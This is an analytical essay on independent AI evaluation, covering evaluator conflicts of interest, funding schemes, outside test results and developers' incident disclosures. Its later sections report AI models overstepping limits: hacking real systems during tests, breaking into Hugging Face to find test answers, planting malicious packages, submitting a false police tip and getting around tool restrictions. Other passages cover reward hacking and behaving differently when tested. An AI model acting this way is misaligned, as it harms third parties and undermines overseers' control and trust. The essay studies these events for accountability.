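Because the field is small, evaluators often know the people whose systems they test. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to disqualify itself under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

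Critics also accuse evaluators of ideological bias. Many evaluators entered the field because they feared that AI could cause a catastrophe, so a sceptic may suspect them of finding what they expected to find. This bias would make them too harsh, while friendship with the developers would make them too lenient, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out. Ideology may also influence which dangers they look for, and an evaluator preoccupied with models escaping human control might neglect ordinary fraud.

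Excluding everyone with strong views would be a mistake, since few people without them have spent years learning to do this work. Brundage and colleagues suggest more practical protections. Evaluators can publish their questions and criteria before they see any results, and keep records good enough for someone else to repeat the work. A larger and more varied group of auditors would also help, because someone inclined to doubt a result could then check it, whether it was alarming or reassuring.

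### Ways to reduce the dependence

The proposed remedies change different parts of the relationship between evaluator and developer.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What happens if the developer refuses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current embedded programmes | The developer | The developer or philanthropists | Bad publicity |
| Pooled fund | The fund's administrator, or still the developer | All developers, through a levy | Bad publicity, unless a law requires access |
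| Random assignment | A lottery among qualified evaluators | The developer or a fund | Bad publicity, unless a law requires access |
| Payment by insurers | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The developer may lose its cover |
| Federally funded research centre | The government | Taxpayers | Bad publicity, unless a law requires access |

With a pooled fund, developers pay a levy to a regulator or an independent administrator, which pays the evaluators. If the developers' combined revenue were $100 billion, even a 0.01% levy would raise $10 million, enough for about ten AAL-2 audits at the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues give. But if each developer could still choose its evaluator, lenient evaluators would still get more work.

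If a lottery decides who evaluates which company, an evaluator gains nothing by pleasing its current client, particularly if a fund, not the company, pays the bill. Researchers have tested this combination of random assignment and payment from a fund on pollution auditors in India. In AI, a new team might need months to understand a developer's systems, so reassigning evaluators for every model would waste a lot of effort. Assignments of two or three years would be more practical. The lottery would also have to be limited to evaluators with the right skills, and in a field such as biological weapons there might be only two or three.

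Insurers have a reason to want accurate reports, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues consider them natural employers for auditors, but an insurer cares mainly about the losses it covers. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer has little reason to pay to find out whether the worst case would cause $1 billion or $100 billion in damage. Some insurers have started to exclude harm from AI altogether.

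The last proposal is for the US government to sponsor a federally funded research and development centre, a laboratory or institute that a nonprofit, university or company runs for the government under a long-term contract. RAND, which helped found a forum for AI evaluators in 2025, already runs several for the defence department. Such centres can usually pay more than the civil service and can work with classified information. Federal rules require them to avoid conflicts of interest and limit their competition with private firms. A centre for AI could keep a permanent staff and its own computers without taking money from developers, which would make it less dependent on them than METR or Apollo Research is.

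A government-sponsored centre would depend on the agency that approves its work and decides whether to renew its contract, so an administration that disliked a finding could put pressure on it. Brundage and colleagues wanted private auditors partly to avoid concentrating power in this way. Congress could reduce the risk by funding more than one centre and guaranteeing each the right to publish. It would also have to give the centres a right to examine the models, because their government contracts wouldn't oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to grant them access.

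## Which testers find the dangers

Supporters of each kind of tester expect it to catch dangers that the others miss. A few published cases provide evidence on this. In each, either a developer and an outsider examined the same model, or an outsider checked a claim the developer had already made.

### Gaps in the safeguards

In 2025, CAISI and UK AISI tested the safeguards on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, by agreement with both companies, which published accounts of the work that September. The testers had unusually good access. They saw safeguards still under development and could use versions of the models with some protections switched off, which helped them work out which layer had stopped an attack. The work lasted months, so they could report a weakness, wait for the repair and try again.

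CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a customer's behalf, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. The institutes also got past Anthropic's classifiers. A patch would not have been enough to address one of their findings, so Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards.

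Both companies had tested these protections themselves and missed the flaws. That is good evidence for using a second team with deep access and plenty of time. It is weaker evidence that the team must belong to a government, since a private firm with the same access and time might have found the same flaws.

### Breaking into a hardened network

The most striking result of 2026 came from UK AISI, but it mostly confirmed what OpenAI, the model's developer, already believed. In August, OpenAI wrote that its tests of the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if, given a general instruction, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems. OpenAI later released the model with a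 Critical rating.

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for the model to find, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed its design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for only four days, from 10 to 13 November, before its release.

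UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attack paths that the institute's staff had not planned. But the conditions favoured the models. UK AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company's security staff might notice an intruder within 15 hours. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than intended. That makes it hard to say how they would have done from the intended starting point, but the error can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed despite it.

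Irregular, a private evaluator, had reached a milder conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened one. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the targets differed. Still, anyone who read only that assessment would have thought the model less dangerous than OpenAI did. On this question, OpenAI's own team gave the earlier and more alarming answer, and UK AISI gave outsiders a reason to believe it.

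### Models that go beyond their instructions

UK AISI discovered that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had acted outside the bounds of a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute ran the exercise with the safeguards off and the internet deliberately left on, which was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

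UK AISI published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic published its own examination of the runs in October. The outside tester, UK AISI, therefore found the behaviour, but partly because it had contained its test badly. It no longer leaves internet access on by default.

Anthropic had meanwhile found similar incidents in its own records, though not all of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and in July disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff noticed in August while gathering files for METR, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident itself,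 but it might not have done so then if an outsider had not asked for the files.

An outside firm had built the exercises involved in all four incidents. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. According to a critic's list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wrote to Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, then retreated from the letter. Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. Anthropic had found most of the evidence itself, and the argument was about how to interpret it.

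Before GPT-6 Astra's release, UK AISI checked whether it would overstep in the same way, this time in scenarios simulated entirely by another AI model. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more unauthorised attacks than with two earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, and the model did this in 29.2% of the simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts the institute's finding with OpenAI's launch announcement, which praised the model for "respecting task boundaries". Both descriptions could be fair, because a model may behave well in office work and badly in a hacking exercise, and a customer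 would want to know about both.

### Checking a company's argument

METR has mostly tested Anthropic's reasoning, and this is where an outside tester's contribution is clearest. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument, in a risk report, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too crude to support much of a conclusion, and that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the verdict on the company's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

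On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which dealt with a harder claim. Anthropic had argued in its August report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) was low. The reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

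METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. It gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The weakness of current models gives no reassurance about stronger ones, whereas good safeguards might continue to work.

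The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring, however careful and skilled they were.

METR got much deeper access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement could be accurate and still give readers the wrong impression, and only someone with both versions could have noticed.

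| Case | Outside tester's access and time | Had the company already found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Safeguards under development, some protections off; months | No |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | Safeguards off; four days for GPT-6.2 Astra | Largely, since OpenAI suspected Critical capability in August |
| Mythos 5's actions outside the exercise | Safeguards off, internet on; 43 runs | No, UK AISI reported it first |
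| Fourth Anthropic hacking incident | Transcripts that Anthropic gathered for METR | No, its first search missed it |
| Weak survey evidence on Opus 4.6 | Some unpublished material | No |
| Weak case against misalignment | The internal report only; a lightweight review | In part, since it listed some limitations itself |

### Skill, access and independence

Different kinds of testers have done better in different cases. OpenAI's team recognised GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability before UK AISI confirmed it. Government testers found weaknesses in safeguards that the companies thought were sound. METR was best at noticing when a company's conclusion went beyond its evidence.

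Access seems to have mattered at least as much as skill. The 2025 testers did well with months of access and a choice of configurations. By July 2026, according to Axios, some evaluators had to share one rate-limited connection to a model and quickly used up their allowance, which would defeat even a good team. Access without skill doesn't help much either. Anthropic had all its own transcripts and still overlooked some of them.

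It is harder to tell whether outsiders found the mistakes because they were independent or because they worked hard. A careful colleague could have spotted the miscounted survey answer. But a company has less reason to look for mistakes in an argument that reaches the conclusion it wants, and an outsider can publish the criticism under its own name. METR agreed with Anthropic's verdict in all these reviews while disputing how the company reached it, so independence did not make the outsiders more pessimistic overall.

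Deeper access can also give the public a better-informed verdict but less evidence to check it against. The October review rested on a single document and appeared without redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rested on extensive private data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions affected them.

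These cases are also a biased sample. A tester who finds a dramatic flaw has a reason to publish, and a company is happy to publicise a flaw it repaired in a day. A tester who spends two weeks and finds nothing rarely writes a report, and nobody reports a danger that every tester missed. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is unusual because the company published how much it had searched as well as what it found. For most testers, outsiders don't know how many attempts it took to produce the published successes. The cases therefore show that each kind of tester can find problems, but not how often it fails.

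### Why a clean result may mean very little

A model may pass a test because it is harmless or because the test was poor, and no tester, whether at a company or a regulator, can tell which from the score alone.

Testers can miss a dangerous ability because of weak elicitation, which means they fail to draw out what a more determined criminal could. Hard tests also tend to be long, so testers run them only a few times. A model that can break into a network on one attempt in five would still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, and a tester might conclude that it lacked the ability.

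Small numbers of attempts make comparisons unreliable too. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an older UK AISI network in three of ten attempts and a later version in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Chance alone could easily produce that gap. The later version also succeeded in three of ten attempts on a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, which is better evidence of progress.

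A model's failure in one area is weak evidence about its ability in another. UK AISI found early on that models' results vary greatly between different kinds of hacking. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra likewise scored 100% on attacking simulated networks but 52% on evading detection. Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is if testers tune their methods on the tasks they later use for scoring, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

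A saturated test is one that the best models pass almost completely. It can still identify weak models, but it can't measure how far strong ones exceed it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of how well models exploit software flaws. The model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may have been harder, or the model may have seen the older ones in training. Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, told Axios that when everyone scores 95%, companies may be training on the test.

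Replacing a saturated test is expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a harder hacking test would need unpublished flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 100 of these flaws would cost $5 million to $10 million and lose much of its value once they became known. Even Zero Energy may already be too easy to rank the next models, except by how quickly and cheaply they break in.

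The same problem affects tests of safeguards. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the disguised hacking requests in the company's test set, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement against attacks the company has thought of. The company also reruns attacks from earlier rounds of testing to check that its fixes still work. Neither test covers new methods of attack.

The most serious problem arises when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would do something dangerous in real use. A safe model passes a test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one that doesn't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. A pass then cuts the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If a dangerous model usually recognises the test and behaves safely during it, it might pass 90% of the time. A pass would then cut the chance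 only to about 9.5%, so the tester would learn almost nothing from it, though a failure would still be informative.

Testers already disagree about how to interpret good behaviour, because a model may behave better when it notices it is being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested and newer models better behaved. It says they disagreed over whether training had improved the newer models or the models had noticed the test. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness might be more common than the company believed. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to work out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave unobserved.

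Designing a better test involves a trade-off between realism and safety. Mythos 5 had access to the real internet, so its behaviour was fairly good evidence of what it would do in the world, but real people bore the consequences. A full simulation protects them, though a model may find it easier to recognise as a test. Looking inside the model or examining records of its ordinary use could help, but both require more access than most outsiders have.

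### Whether evaluations reassure more than they protect

Some critics think outside evaluation does harm. Most of them fear that AI could cause human extinction, so they share many evaluators' worries but object to their strategy. They argue that a test protects people only if a bad result forces somebody to act, and they know of no model that a developer had to withhold because of an outside evaluation. Until such a requirement exists, they say, developers can point to the evaluators as a sign of responsibility and release the model anyway.

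The critics also object to where testing places the burden of proof. They say that if experts can't agree whether a technology might kill everyone, its makers should have to prove that it won't. Currently, development continues unless a tester shows that a particular model is dangerous. That is a lot to ask of a tester with a few days and limited access, given how little a clean result can mean. Evaluators also depend on developers' goodwill. As Chan put it, "you have to stay on their good side."

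METR's October review illustrates the complaint. The reviewers judged the evidence far from adequate but the risk probably low, and a company or a busy official could easily repeat only the second judgment. The reviewers can hardly be blamed for that, since they stated both and explained the second. But because the review was voluntary, Anthropic was free to carry on whatever they concluded.

Evaluators and their defenders reply that a legislature can't require tests that nobody knows how to run. Their work now produces tests that later laws can require. Some laws already exist, including the EU's, which lets officials restrict a model. They add that officials and companies do act on findings. OpenAI and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses that government testers reported in 2025, and after the Zero Energy result the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences.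 UK AISI has itself said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe.

This reply is convincing for faults that a company can repair, because repairing a model costs less than cancelling it. It is less convincing for a finding that would require a developer to stop. Amodei lists the delay of Mythos among Anthropic's costly decisions for safety, but the company made that decision itself. The US government did force the suspension of Fable 5 in June, but only after another company made a discovery outside the formal evaluations. The critics' case would be much weaker if an evaluator's bad result had stopped a release against the developer's wishes, but neither example shows that this can happen.

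They are less convincing when they suggest giving up on evaluation. Without UK AISI's runs, customers might have been the first to discover Mythos 5's behaviour, and the public would have only OpenAI's word for what GPT-6 Astra can do to a network. A ban or a pause would also need people who can tell whether a developer is obeying it. Their argument is stronger when it is about how officials use the results, since failing a test is usually good evidence of danger but passing is, at present, poor evidence of safety.

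## Whether companies test fully and report unwelcome results

A developer that finds a danger in its model may have to delay a product while its competitors release theirs. Critics say this gives the developer a reason to skip a test, cut one short, keep a bad result quiet, or carry on despite the result. These four failures leave different evidence. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing from one that never tested, and a company that publishes every bad result may seem open even if it ignores them all. The motive is even harder to establish, because the same mistake can result from overwork or greed.

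### Missing reports and unkept promises

Several well-known lapses date from 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card, a short system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. Customers were using these models before anyone outside the companies could read the test results. The late or missing cards don't prove that the companies skipped the tests, and Google said it had tested its model before release.

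For the summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, collected evidence on seven developers under 33 headings and asked outside experts to grade them. Only three of the seven, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive tests for large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

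In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023. They wrote a detailed rubric for each promise and gave credit for what a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their models' weights from theft.

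Both exercises rely heavily on what companies publish. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't describe how would get a zero from Wang and colleagues. The scores are therefore good evidence of failures to report but weak evidence of failures to test. They also predate California's SB 53, which makes some of this reporting compulsory.

### Shorter tests

The evidence on testing time comes mostly from testers. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days to evaluate new models, where they had once had months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. In July 2026, testers told Axios that AI companies sometimes gave them days instead of weeks. These reports rest on complaints from people who want more time, not on measurements, and neither article gives figures for comparing companies.

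A hurried schedule also makes a model look safer, whether or not the company intends it to, because finding a dangerous capability takes less time than ruling one out. UK AISI showed in four days that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into the institute's hardened network, but four days would have been too short to show that the model couldn't.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and cut the test environment off from the internet, except through an internal service that supplied software packages. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August contains a long list of warnings:

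- Around 26 May, an internal team saw models leaving messages for each other in the package service and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, staff discovered that models had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found.
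- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations. The next day, models began getting out through a different flaw.
- Between 11 and 13 July, the models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of software.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. It knew an AI system was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. It linked the activity to the intrusion and told Hugging Face on 20 July, then told the public on 21 July.

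Two days from detection to disclosure is fast, though Hugging Face had already made the break-in public. OpenAI took longer to explain what had gone wrong, and within days it faced calls to release more information (Forlini, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). By 29 July, Hugging Face had published an in-depth account, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). The full account of the missed warnings came only in the August report. OpenAI admitted that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

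This is the best-documented case of a company failing to act on a result. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the models' messages, although another team had noticed them in May. That looks more like disorganisation than concealment, but a desire for speed probably played a part. OpenAI resumed hacking tests two days after discovering that models had taken over one of its own systems. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was now imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", so the earlier, looser controls had presumably let its researchers work faster.

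### Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had found three break-ins by 24 July. All three had happened during hacking exercises that an outside firm had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

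In the most harmful case, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web address. It attacked the real company instead, took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It carried on after recognising that the company was real. In another case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

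The earliest of the first three break-ins happened in April, and the fourth, which Anthropic found in August, had happened in January. The two companies that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed anything. Anthropic therefore volunteered something its victims might never have discovered, which is better evidence of candour than OpenAI's disclosure of a break-in that was already public. But Anthropic searched only after OpenAI's news had given officials and reporters a reason to ask every developer about similar break-ins. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

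Anthropic had kept the transcripts for months without noticing what was in them. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admitted that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Except for some high-risk evaluations, it had generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic had run the tests to find out how well its models could hack, but had not adequately checked what else the models did during them.

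Anthropic's tests before release were also incomplete, and had not revealed that its models would behave this badly. The company later wrote that it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted area.

Anthropic's first explanation was more favourable to its models than the evidence justified. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the signs were unambiguous.

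Anthropic blamed the flaws in its first account on its wish to disclose quickly. It corrected the account voluntarily, but almost six weeks later. A company that reports an incident promptly should probably publish the facts first and hold back any reassuring explanation until someone has checked it.

### The October report and the false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic published a list of less serious incidents from its evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude had

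- used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considered the real-world effects minimal, but it did not name the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check that judgment.

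On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police have spoken publicly about the case. According to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them.

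The police therefore learned of the tip 81 days after Claude submitted it. A false statement to the police can go unnoticed that long when the company responsible for it is the only one likely to recognise it as false. The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to discover the submission, so they don't show that anyone at the company delayed reporting a known incident for more than two months. The harm was small mainly because the tip went to the spam records. If an investigator had followed it up in July, a warning in October would have come too late to prevent the wasted work.

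| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer told those affected | When the developer's role became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three disclosed breaches | From April | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | 27 July, though one organisation could not be reached | 30 July |
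| Anthropic's fourth breach | January | Anthropic, in August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic | 7 October | By 9 October |

In the first three rows, the developer disclosed the incident publicly within weeks of noticing it, and in two cases within days. Most of the delay came earlier, while nobody at the company knew what its models had done. A legal deadline for reporting known incidents would not have shortened that period, though a duty to monitor tests while they run might have.

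### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company's safety staff are often the first to learn of a bad result, and they depend on the company for their jobs. On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to review the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

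OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details.

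The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of looking at an executive's email, which it had let her access for recruiting. She says she had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't complete the request. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

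In a letter of 8 October, they denied leaking concerns to a news site about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They also warned that the company might use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access, as Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

The public evidence isn't enough to decide between these accounts. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't share without breaching confidentiality, and the researchers may be right that their work was the real cause. OpenAI has not ended its relationship with METR, which is part of the company's pilot for embedded evaluators, but the pilot is narrower than Sam Altman originally promised.

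The dismissals could discourage candour even if OpenAI was justified. Colleagues who don't know which messages to METR were improper, if any were, can't tell which of their own might be, so their safest course is to say less to evaluators. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing clear rules on what staff may share with an evaluator and letting someone outside the safety team's chain of command decide disputed cases.

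### Decisions that cost the companies something

Companies have also made expensive decisions for safety. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The danger was at least partly real. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

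Sceptics suspected that Anthropic's restriction on the release of Mythos was a sales technique. A writer for Tom's Hardware thought the marketing was heavy on spin and deliberately frightening, but accepted that such a model could make software more secure. A company can profit from telling customers that its product is too powerful to sell, so the restriction may have served both safety and marketing. Limiting a release is also only as effective as the security around it, and unauthorised users got access to Mythos after a series of security failures involving outside suppliers.

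Some of Anthropic's less visible decisions are harder to explain as marketing. In February it threw away three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing that the model was learning to fool the system that scored it. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month, and its reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic did all this before the summer's disclosures, but the public learned of it from the company's own account in August. In that account, Anthropic also admitted that reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

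Both companies slowed down after the incidents. OpenAI shut off access to the unreleased research model that had done most of the hacking, and delayed the release of Astra. Anthropic paused some evaluations and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its training. In October it also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). That makes accidents less likely but also makes the tests less realistic. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wanted companies to take such steps "proactively" next time, before a model gets out of control.

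### Whether this conduct would survive stronger competition

The restriction on Mythos Preview is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do under competitive pressure. The model was well ahead of the trend, so the company could hold it back for a while with less risk of losing customers to an equally capable competitor. On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with additional safeguards. By then OpenAI had a model with similar abilities. Anthropic may have waited until its safeguards were ready, or it may have found further waiting too expensive, and the timing fits both explanations equally well.

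The pauses in August have the same limitation. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work at about the same time, under public scrutiny, so neither fell far behind its main rival. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) observed that both were delaying or staging some releases but that "neither is stopping". A harder test would be a company that found a serious danger on its own, was behind its competitors, and could expect nobody else to notice. Such a company would also be the least likely to publish the evidence.

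The companies themselves don't seem confident that good conduct would last. In August, Anthropic warned of a "race to the bottom" and called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to set its pace. If a thorough test takes three weeks and only one company runs it, that company loses sales to its rivals, while the public gets most of the benefit. A requirement that applied to all of them would remove that disadvantage. This reasoning holds even if Anthropic's motives are selfish, as they could be, since a leading company benefits from a slowdown that keeps everyone in their present order.

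### What outsiders could not have learned alone

Outsiders found some of the summer's incidents. Hugging Face caught the intruder on its own servers, and UK AISI reported what Mythos 5 had done in the institute's own test. But Hugging Face could not determine whose model had attacked it until OpenAI told it. Two of Anthropic's victims did not know they were victims, and the Philadelphia police had no reason to check their spam for a message from an AI.

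Outsiders would have found it even harder to learn what the companies had known beforehand. Nobody at Hugging Face could have seen OpenAI's alarm of 27 June or the advice not to stop the evaluation. OpenAI's models also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, and Hugging Face could not have learned that from its records. An investigator with legal powers might have got the documents eventually. The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in August as part of an investigation into the breach, but by then OpenAI had said publicly that its models were responsible.

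This dependence makes it risky to rank companies by the number of incidents they report. A developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. Until 23 July, Anthropic could truthfully have told a regulator that it knew of no such break-ins, although its models had already carried out four.

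## Whether public bodies have the capacity and independence to test

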